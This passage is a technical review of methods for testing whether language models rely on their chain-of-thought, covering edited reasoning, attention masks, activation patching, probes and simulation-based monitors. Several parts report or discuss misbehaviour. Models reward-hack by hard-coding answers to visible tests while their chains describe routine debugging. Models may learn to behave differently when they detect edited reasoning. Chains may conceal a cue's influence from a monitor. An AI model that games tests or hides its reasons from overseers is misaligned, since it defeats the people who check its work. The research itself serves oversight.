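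| Dataset | Accuracy | Self-consistency ($F_{\text{ID}}$) | Strong score ($F_{\text{Strong}}$) | Followed the edit, if self-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83% → 85% |
| AVeriTeC | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43% → 31% |
| TabFact | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68% → 79% |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55% → 62% |

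RiceChem had the largest rise in the strong score, but nearly all of it came from better agreement between the model's grades and its own unedited checklists. When the two agreed, the model followed edits about as often as it had before training. Training may mainly have taught it to count the ticked items correctly, which is useful but doesn't mean it ignored the checklist before.

On AVeriTeC, Qwen became much more accurate and self-consistent without following edits more often. It could already judge 83% of the claims correctly without a checklist, so it rarely needed one. Since there are only two possible verdicts, a habit of switching verdicts after edits would have raised the strong score. The flat result suggests Qwen did not learn that habit on this dataset. Llama 3.1 8B gained at most 3 points on three datasets and 12 on CRUXEval, where its results varied widely between training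 runs.

### Copying the last result

A model can also pass the directional test by copying the last number in its reasoning. Suppose the experimenter changes only the last line of the theatre chain, to 100 × 3 = 310. The model can then give the implied answer, 310, by copying it. Copying also works if the experimenter changes the first step and updates every later line to match, because the new answer, 330, then appears in the text. A model that copies does depend on its last line, but its success doesn't show that any earlier step mattered.

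Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found in *Process or Result?* that even reasoning models can adopt a false final result after correct steps. They asked DeepSeek-R1 to multiply 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, changed one digit of the product in its reasoning, and gave the reasoning back to it as its previous thought. In its new answer, the model listed the correct partial products and added them up. At the last addition, it wrote the altered product, although the numbers it was adding summed to the original product.

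On word problems with one altered digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the false digit in every scored case. Prompts that warned of errors helped DeepSeek-R1 but not the other two. There were only six problems, and DeepSeek-R1 gave no final answer to some, so the exact rates are unreliable. In the arithmetic tests, the models generally resisted the errors better when Cui and colleagues changed more digits. This fits the idea that the models checked the result only roughly.

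Liu studied copying more closely in three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. When these models wrote their own reasoning, the final answer matched the last number in it at least 96% of the time. We would expect this if the last line held the result, so Liu edited the reasoning to see which part the models used. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K problems that each model had originally solved. In every case, the model had to answer immediately.

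| Text before the answer | Qwen 1.5B (%) | Llama 1B (%) | Gemma 2B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10.6 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 7.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Correct steps, cut off before the answer | 39.9 | 18.3 | 5.8 |

Removing the wrong number helped all three models, so it had kept them from doing some calculations they could do. About three quarters of the answers they recovered needed just one more operation.

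How often Qwen copied a wrong number also depended on the wording around it. Qwen copied the number 89% of the time when the text presented it as the answer, but only 21% when the number followed the word "Note". Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters copied much less often, at 4.5% to 32% depending on the model and the number. A larger model may still copy when the error is hard to see, as with one wrong digit in a 15-digit product.

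Copying can also come from training. Paul and colleagues noticed that the reasoning in their multiple-choice data often contained the answer, and that a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way learned to copy it.

### Requiring a fresh calculation

To rule out copying, the experimenter can edit an early step, remove every later result and check that the implied answer doesn't appear in the remaining text. In the theatre problem, changing 120 to 130 and cutting the reasoning off there leaves the model two calculations to do. The implied answer, 330, isn't in the prompt, and copying 130 counts as a miss.

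Some answers are harder to spot than a final number. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes testing whether the model can answer from each reasoning step alone, and removing the steps where it can. Shukla and colleagues bar any edit that mentions or hints at the implied answer. But their edits leave all the other steps in place, so the model could still copy the old results unless the experimenter removed them too.

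Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) ran a similar test in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to write out long multiplication, changed one number in its working, deleted everything after that number and compared the model's new answer with a simulation. In one case, they changed a carried digit from 2 to 4 while the model was multiplying 8,493 by 7. The model continued with the new digit and wrote 59,471 instead of 59,451, matching the simulation.

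When the edit did not have the predicted effect, the most common cause was a different shortcut. In one example, the researchers changed a carried digit from 0 to 9 while the model was multiplying 7,967 by 1,000. The next digit changed as expected, but the model still wrote the correct product. It had apparently copied 7,967 from the question, since multiplying by 1 leaves a number unchanged. A model can therefore use some written steps and ignore others in the same chain.

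Zhu and colleagues made some of their edits to the final result, where copying the edited value would also have counted as success. Their overall success rate therefore mixes fresh calculation with copying. Reporting the rate separately for each position in the chain would show how much of it required calculation.

A model could pass even the stricter version without relying on its reasoning in ordinary use. It might follow its steps only when they look edited and otherwise answer directly from the question. Training could teach this behavior if it rewards the answer that the steps imply only when the steps have been edited. More natural edits would make the behavior harder to learn, but no known study has tested for this behavior.

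### Following mistakes and correcting them

Most content edits introduce a mistake, so training a model to follow them may teach it to stop correcting mistakes. Suppose 10% of a model's chains contain an error and the model corrects 60% of these errors. If all its other answers are correct, its accuracy is 96%. If it always followed its steps, its accuracy would be 90%. The loss in accuracy grows with the length of the chain. With a 1% chance of error at each step, about 39% of 50-step chains would contain at least one error.

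A high follow-through rate can therefore be a bad sign. When Paul and colleagues gave models reasoning from an altered version of a mathematics problem, accuracy fell by 56 points for ChatGPT and only 21 for GPT-4. They found that GPT-4 treated the altered steps as mistakes and continued with correct ones. Ranking the models by follow-through would place ChatGPT higher because it missed mistakes that GPT-4 caught.

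FRODO's higher accuracy shows that training on counterfactual chains doesn't have to make a model less accurate overall, but it doesn't show that the model can still correct mistakes. FRODO's second model reads the reasoning and outputs only an answer, so it can't point out an error.

Edits that repair a faulty chain avoid the conflict, because following them leads to the correct answer. Somov and colleagues found that models usually followed these repairs less often than they followed edits that introduced an error. Training on more repairs might help, but a model could also get the correct answer from the question alone, so a correct answer after a repair is weaker evidence that the model used its steps.

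Another reply is to score self-correction separately. In the theatre problem, a model could get credit for answering 330, or for pointing out that 8 × 15 is 120 and then answering 300. It would get none for answering 310, or for answering 300 without mentioning the error. *RFEval* applies a similar rule, accepting open corrections but not silent ones. But its overall score also requires either the new reasoning or the final answer to reach a different conclusion from the original, so a model that immediately corrected the inserted mistake and returned to its first conclusion would still fail.

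Keeping the two scores separate avoids this problem. Adding them together would create another, because a model that always answered from the question could compare its answer with the edited chain, point out the error and get full credit without following any of the steps. The experimenter should therefore include some edits that the model cannot recognise as mistakes. Suppose the model had looked up the number of broken seats and only its chain records the result. If the experimenter changes 20 to 30, the model has no way to detect the change, and the only reasonable answer is (120 − 30) × 3 = 270. A model could still pass this test while ignoring the steps it can work out for itself.

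## Checks that do not edit the reasoning text

Even the follow-through rate comes from edited reasoning, and a model could learn to follow its steps only when they look edited. If training makes a model rely more on its reasoning, the gain should also appear when the model works from its own unaltered words. LIFT's truncation gains involve no inserted text, and resampling uses only text the model wrote, but both still interrupt the reasoning. Other checks leave the text unchanged and instead alter which parts of it the model can draw on, the numbers that represent the words inside the model, or the question.

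### Hiding the question or the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat reasoning as information that should travel from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$, with no shortcut from $P$ straight to $A$. They set three requirements:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer, so the uncertainty that remains after reading it, the entropy $H(A \mid C)$, is low.
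- **Completeness:** for someone who has read the chain, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, or $I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$.
- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the chain.

The detector from the pencil example would meet the first requirement, because anyone who reads 6 × 12 = 72 and 72 + 15 = 87 can tell that it will answer 87. Jia, Benton and Easley measure sufficiency by having a separate model read the chain, so the result describes the text, not how the original model used it.

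For the other two requirements, they use attention, the mechanism through which each new token draws on earlier ones. They block attention from the answer to the prompt, or from the answer to the chain, and compare the model's answer probabilities with the usual ones:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid C)\bigr)$$

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p(A \mid P, C)\,\|\,p(A \mid P)\bigr)$$

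KL-DE, for "direct effect", should be small in a model that works from its chain, and KL-Nec, for "necessity", should be large. Suppose the reader and the detector both normally give 87 a probability of 0.95. With invented numbers, and counting all other answers as one alternative, the two measures separate them:

| | Reader | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 87 with the question hidden | 0.90 | 0.20 |
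| KL-DE | 0.02 | 1.34 |
| Probability of 87 with the reasoning hidden | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| KL-Nec | 1.34 | 0 |

But a model that loses access to its reasoning is in an unfamiliar situation. If the detector had also learned to switch answers in that situation, its KL-Nec could also reach 1.34. Switching would not help it on KL-DE, where a model does well by keeping its answer, but it could still do well there by copying the last number in its chain.

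Jia, Benton and Easley's second pair of measures hides nothing. For each token, the researchers calculate how strongly the model's loss on the answer responds to a tiny change in that token's internal representation. Let $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$ be the totals for the prompt, the chain and the answer. The necessity version is the chain's share:

$$\text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

Grad-DE has $G_P$ in the numerator instead. Since the model reads its own chain throughout, there is no odd text to detect. But the gradient describes how the answer would respond to a very small edit, and CSR trains a model to respond strongly to edits. A habit of switching answers after odd text could therefore raise Grad-Nec as well. The measure also depends on the chain's length because it sums sensitivity over tokens. If the prompt and a 100-token chain have equal totals, the chain's share is about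 half. With 300 tokens of the same average sensitivity, it would be about three quarters, although no step has become more important.

To validate the measures, the researchers added hints to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed a model's answer. Four language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that 89.4% of Qwen3-8B's chains did, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The entropy and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. KL-Nec ranked the distilled model as more faithful, because hiding the chain changed Qwen's answer probabilities less.

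This may be because the hint stays in the prompt when the chain is hidden, so a model that openly follows the hint can follow it again without its chain. A measure of sensitivity therefore gave the lower score to the model that was more open about its reasons, even though neither model had trained on that measure and the reasoning text was unedited. With only two models, each measure had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. Acknowledging a hint also isn't the same as relying on the reasoning steps. Jia and colleagues prefer the gradient measures, partly because KL-DE becomes erratic when a model is almost certain of its answer, but they call all the measures diagnostics, not definitive causal tests.

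### Training that never rewards a changed answer

Jia and colleagues also trained models to send more information through the chain of thought. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to each prompt and training favours those that earn more reward. They rewarded correct answers or code that passed tests. They changed only how the model learned from the responses.

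| Method | Change to the learning step |
|---|---|
| Update mask | Answer tokens can't attend to the prompt |
| Gradient mask | Answer tokens can attend to the prompt, but training can't directly strengthen that link |
| CoT Gradient | Only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the parameters |
| FACT | The prompt's internal representation is disturbed, and the model learns to cope |

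A model gains nothing here by reacting to edited reasoning, which removes the main incentive to become a detector.

In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters solved arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, while its chains seldom contained the guessed number. All four methods made chains contain the number much more often. This measure can overstate how often chains mention the guess, since a chain that works out 87 by itself also counts as mentioning a correct guess of 87.

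In a more convincing test, the researchers changed the guess either in the prompt or in the chain and compared how far each change moved the answer probabilities. With ordinary training, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, changing the chain had about as much effect as changing the prompt, or more. This test does edit the chain, but none of the models had trained on such edits.

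In the second experiment, models repaired faulty programs and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. Many learned to write a lookup table of answers to those tests, so their programs failed hidden tests. After ordinary training, the chain almost never revealed the lookup table and described routine debugging instead. The table appeared in the chain much more often with CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT. The gradient mask did not help. A language model judge found the same pattern, so the result doesn't depend on how a program searched the chains for code.

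The methods made the cheating visible, which is what an overseer needs from a chain of thought, but none of them stopped it. In the third experiment, models were trained on mathematics without any hints and given wrong hints only in testing. The model trained with CoT Gradient followed the hints about as often as the ordinarily trained model, but its chains of thought kept showing the hints' influence, while the ordinarily trained model's chains showed it less and less.

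### Replacing hidden states instead of words

At each layer, a model represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. In activation patching, an experimenter runs the model on two versions of a text and copies hidden states from one run into the other. The text in the run that receives them stays the same, but the model processes it as if some of the words had been different.

In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) run a model on a question once with reasoning and once without. They then replace the hidden states of the reasoning tokens with states from the run without reasoning, one layer at a time. The resulting drop in the log-probability of the answer is $\Delta_{\text{cot}}$.

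Replacing hidden states can upset a model whatever those states represent. The researchers therefore patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, average the drop over several draws, and call it $\Delta_{\text{ctrl}}$. Leaving aside some safeguards for very small values, their score for a layer is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; \Delta_{\text{cot}} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl}})}{\Delta_{\text{cot}} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl}}}$$

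If patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching other tokens, the control, lowers it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. If the control drop is instead 0.55, the model is sensitive to patching in general, and the score falls to 0.04. The control serves the same purpose as a placebo edit, but the two sets of tokens match only in number, not in content or distance from the answer.

Averaged over layers, the score ranged from zero to 0.123 across 11 models. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model trained for reasoning, scored 0.082, and the much larger Phi-4 scored 0.0065. These numbers come from a pilot study. The hand-written test set has eight prompts, one of the models profiled in detail has only 0.5 billion parameters, and the published profiles on StrategyQA cover 20 questions each. The results table also has identical rows for two models, which looks like a copying error.

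The researchers wrote the reasoning in the eight prompts themselves. For (23 + 17) × 3, the reasoning ends with 40 × 3 = 120, so patching removes the answer along with the steps. A high score could mean that the model copies the last number. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, a model may have read the reasoning at an earlier layer and moved what it needed elsewhere.

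Patching is more informative when the experimenter knows which answer should follow. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models chains of invented facts to look up. A simple case might state that Blim's guide is Torv and Torv's guide is Grun, then ask for the guide of Blim's guide. The model writes Torv as its first step and answers Grun. In a second run, the first fact names Sarp instead, and the prompt also gives Sarp's guide. The researchers copied the hidden states for "Sarp" into the first run where the model had written "Torv", and counted a success only if the model answered with Sarp's guide.

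They also made the same change by editing the text, and scored it the same way. For Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Intervention | Gave the predicted answer (%) |
|---|---|
| Editing the word | 88.2 |
| Patching the step's hidden states | 76.9 |
| Patching the fact in the prompt | 83 |
| Patching a random position | 11.3 |

The content of most written steps therefore influenced the answer. Among steps that could be both edited and patched, 111 changed the answer as predicted only when edited and 14 only when patched. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the steps matter, especially on the easiest problems, where the gap between the two methods was about 20 points. But patching the underlying fact, on which the whole answer depends, succeeded only 83% of the time, so some of the gap probably comes from patches that failed to take effect.

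The same model, Qwen3-4B, scored exactly zero in the pilot study. The pilot asked yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, many of which a model can answer directly, whereas no model can guess the guide of an invented person. The scores also measure different things, since one tracks a drop in probability and the other a switch to a particular answer. A zero on one task is therefore weak evidence of how the same model would score on another.

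A model trained to notice contradictions might still react to a patched state, because the state for "Sarp" contradicts the facts in the prompt just as the word would. Requiring the model to give the specific answer predicted from the patch guards against this, as it does with edited text. No known study has used patching to compare a model before and after training with CSR or LIFT.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes patching in the other direction, copying a state from a model's reasoning into a run where the model has to answer immediately, to test whether the state contains the solution. As a control on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers took the patches that had worked and replaced each with a random state of the same size. The model still answered correctly in 20.7% of those cases, so those successes did not require anything in the original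 state. Without this control, a researcher would have credited them to the reasoning.

### Reading hidden states without changing them

A probe is a simple classifier used to predict information from a model's hidden states. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used probes alongside a score that measures how much the model's preference for the correct answer weakens when a reasoning step is corrupted and the rest are deleted.

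In one task, Gemma 2 9B had to name the next closing bracket in a string like `[{<` while keeping count of the open brackets. A probe could read the count from the model's hidden states 82.0% of the time, but the model solved none of the problems. The researchers conclude that a model can represent information it needs and still fail to use it.

The result is weaker than it looks. The reasoning states the count at every step, as in "stack depth is 2", and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of the step, so it may have recovered little more than the number just written. An accuracy of exactly zero is also suspicious, because guessing among a few kinds of bracket should sometimes succeed. The format of Gemma's answers may have caused the zero.

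Results on a set of logic puzzles show this more clearly. All three models solved at least 99% of the puzzles, and the probe predicted whether the conclusion was true or false.

| Model | Probe accuracy (%) | Preference lost after a corrupted step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 91.7 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.8 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7 | −52.5 |

The negative figure means Gemma favoured the correct answer more strongly after the corruption. The hidden states encoded the conclusion about equally well in all three models, but the models' responses to a corrupted step varied widely. If CSR raised a model's change rate and a probe found the steps' content in that model, the probe would not show whether the answer depended on that content.

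Ye and colleagues also followed how hidden states move as a chain unfolds. If $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the state at token $t$ in a middle layer, the directness of the path is

$$\text{TAS} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{h}_T - \mathbf{h}_0 \rVert}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \mathbf{h}_t - \mathbf{h}_{t-1} \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the states moved in a straight line. The measure fell steadily along Llama's chains but hardly changed along Gemma's, which the researchers took as a sign that Gemma's answer was settled in advance. But it also hardly changed for DeepSeek-Coder, the model that responded most to corrupted steps in the logic puzzles.

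### Predicting answers to changed questions

Another approach tests whether a model's reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do, without touching its internals. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a cue to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the two options. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the cue. If the cue decided the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the simulator will probably guess wrong.

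Their training method takes chains that mislead the simulator and has the original model rewrite them until the simulator predicts correctly. Training then makes the rewritten chains more likely and the misleading ones less likely. In one example, someone has eaten the last doughnut, which her husband was saving, and the user suggests that this wasn't wrong. gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user both before and after training. Before training, its reasoning noted the user's opinion but justified the answer by moral standards and never said that the opinion had influenced it. Afterwards, its reasoning explained why the act would usually count as wrong and stated that it would adjust to the user's view.

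Hase and Potts score the simulator as a monitor that has to catch the cases where the cue changed the answer:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced cases caught} \times (1 - \text{false alarm rate})}$$

A monitor that never flags a cue's influence scores zero, even when cues rarely affect the answer. On MMLU exam questions, training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by about 35 points. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the share of cue-influenced cases caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator given only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

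The gain was much smaller for cues that argue against an option, for example by marking it "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". These cues changed the answers of Qwen3-235B-A22B almost as often as cues in favour of an option did, 18% of the time against 22%. The researchers trained on these discouraging cues too, and the model fitted the training examples perfectly. On new questions, however, its score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for encouraging cues. A method can therefore teach a model to report one kind of influence while barely improving its reporting of a similar kind.

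When the changed questions varied more widely, simulation accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and on two of four datasets the simulator without the reasoning also improved. This suggests the model's answers had become easier to predict, not that its reasoning had become more informative. Training on cues did not carry over to these broader changes, and training on the broader changes did not carry over to cues. Hase and Potts suggest that a model can't easily explain the right thing if it doesn't know what will change in the question.

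Simulation can also fail to detect that a model doesn't rely on its reasoning. If the pencil question changes from 6 boxes to 5, the reader and the detector will both answer 75, and any competent simulator will predict that answer for both. Hase and Potts avoid the easiest such cases by selecting broader questions on which the simulator and the model disagree. Even then, a chain can accurately describe an influence on the answer that doesn't act through the chain. For example, the sentence about adjusting to the user's view may correctly report a decision the model made outside the chain.

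This score can also rise for the wrong reason. Training gives five times the usual weight to chains that help the simulator when the answer alone would not, and in most of these cases the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts note that a larger weight can make the model follow cues more often. The model would then get more reward partly because it had become easier to influence.

### Removing the route around the reasoning

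A developer can try to block a model's shortcut from question to answer instead of testing for it. *CASE* combines special training with a mask that stops the answer from attending to the question. The model can still attend to the question while it writes its reasoning, and on multiple-choice problems it can still attend to the options when it answers.

The training uses four kinds of example. The first is an ordinary question with correct reasoning. The second pairs the same question with different reasoning and the answer that reasoning leads to. The third adds a misleading hint to the question but keeps the correct reasoning, and the fourth leaves out the question. In the last three kinds, the model learns only from the answer. Because the altered reasoning is paired with a specific answer, the model gets no credit for switching to an arbitrary one, as it could under CSR.

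The table shows what each part contributes for Llama 3.1 8B on the easier ARC science questions. The last three columns give the share of answers that changed after an intervention. Lower is better in the final column, where the question changes and the reasoning text stays fixed.

| | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning replaced by dots (%) | Reasoning replaced by a counterfactual chain (%) | Question changed (%) |
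|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.2 | 4.2 | 96.2 | 35.8 |
| Training only | 94.6 | 7.8 | 99.4 | 23.0 |
| Mask only | 93.4 | 61.0 | 96.8 | 1.8 |
| Both | 94.4 | 63.6 | 97.6 | 0.2 |

The mask produces nearly all of the rise in the second column, even in a model with no special training. This is almost inevitable, because a model that can't see the question and has its reasoning replaced with dots has little to answer from except the options. The score shows that the mask works as designed, but not that the model has learned anything about using its steps.

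Without the mask, training raised the score for counterfactual chains, which the model trained on, in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. It lowered the score for dots in 8 of them. As in the experiments by Sun and colleagues, doing better on one test did not reliably mean doing better on another.

The score for dots can also reach values that reliance on the reasoning can't explain. On StrategyQA's true-or-false questions, 99.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers changed with both parts of the method in place. A model with no useful information should match its original answer about half the time by chance. To change almost every answer, it would have to consistently give the opposite answer or respond with something other than "true" or "false".

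Information from the question may also reach the answer indirectly. *CASE* proves that the answer can't draw directly on the question, but acknowledges that the hidden states of the reasoning tokens may still carry information from it. A model could work out 87 while writing its first step, store it in the hidden state of a comma, and retrieve it when it answers. The answer would then depend on the token positions the reasoning occupies, but not on the content of the reasoning.

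Other work provides evidence for this concern. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) traces how a suggestion in a prompt influenced two models. It reports that patching the question, the whitespace and punctuation in the response, or both restored 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the suggestion's effect as patching the same number of random tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) notes that a hidden state taken from a chain of thought with a wrong conclusion can still lead the model to the correct answer.

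In one of the checks on *CASE*, the question also probably reached the answer through the hidden states of the reasoning. On true-or-false questions, the method normally hides only 80% of the question, because the model needs some of the text to identify the statement it is judging. When the researchers hid all of it from Llama's answer, changing the question still changed 65.0% of the answers, although the reasoning text stayed the same. Guessing would change about half. On the ARC questions the figure was only 0.2%, so the leak seems to depend on the task.

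Deleting the question and having the model read its reasoning again from scratch should close this route, since the hidden states would then depend only on the text and the options. When the researchers tried this on ARC with the trained model, accuracy fell only slightly, to 93.8%, so the written reasoning was nearly always enough to reach the answer. But replacing the reasoning with dots now changed only 37.4% of answers, and changing the deleted question still changed 20.2%, which should be almost impossible. Until someone explains those two figures, they are a poor basis for preferring the mask.

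Running a model with the mask always on removes the detector's most direct shortcut, whatever the model's training rewarded. If a model has only trained with *CASE* and runs without the mask, the shortcut is available again, so an evaluator would have to measure reliance on the reasoning with the mask off.
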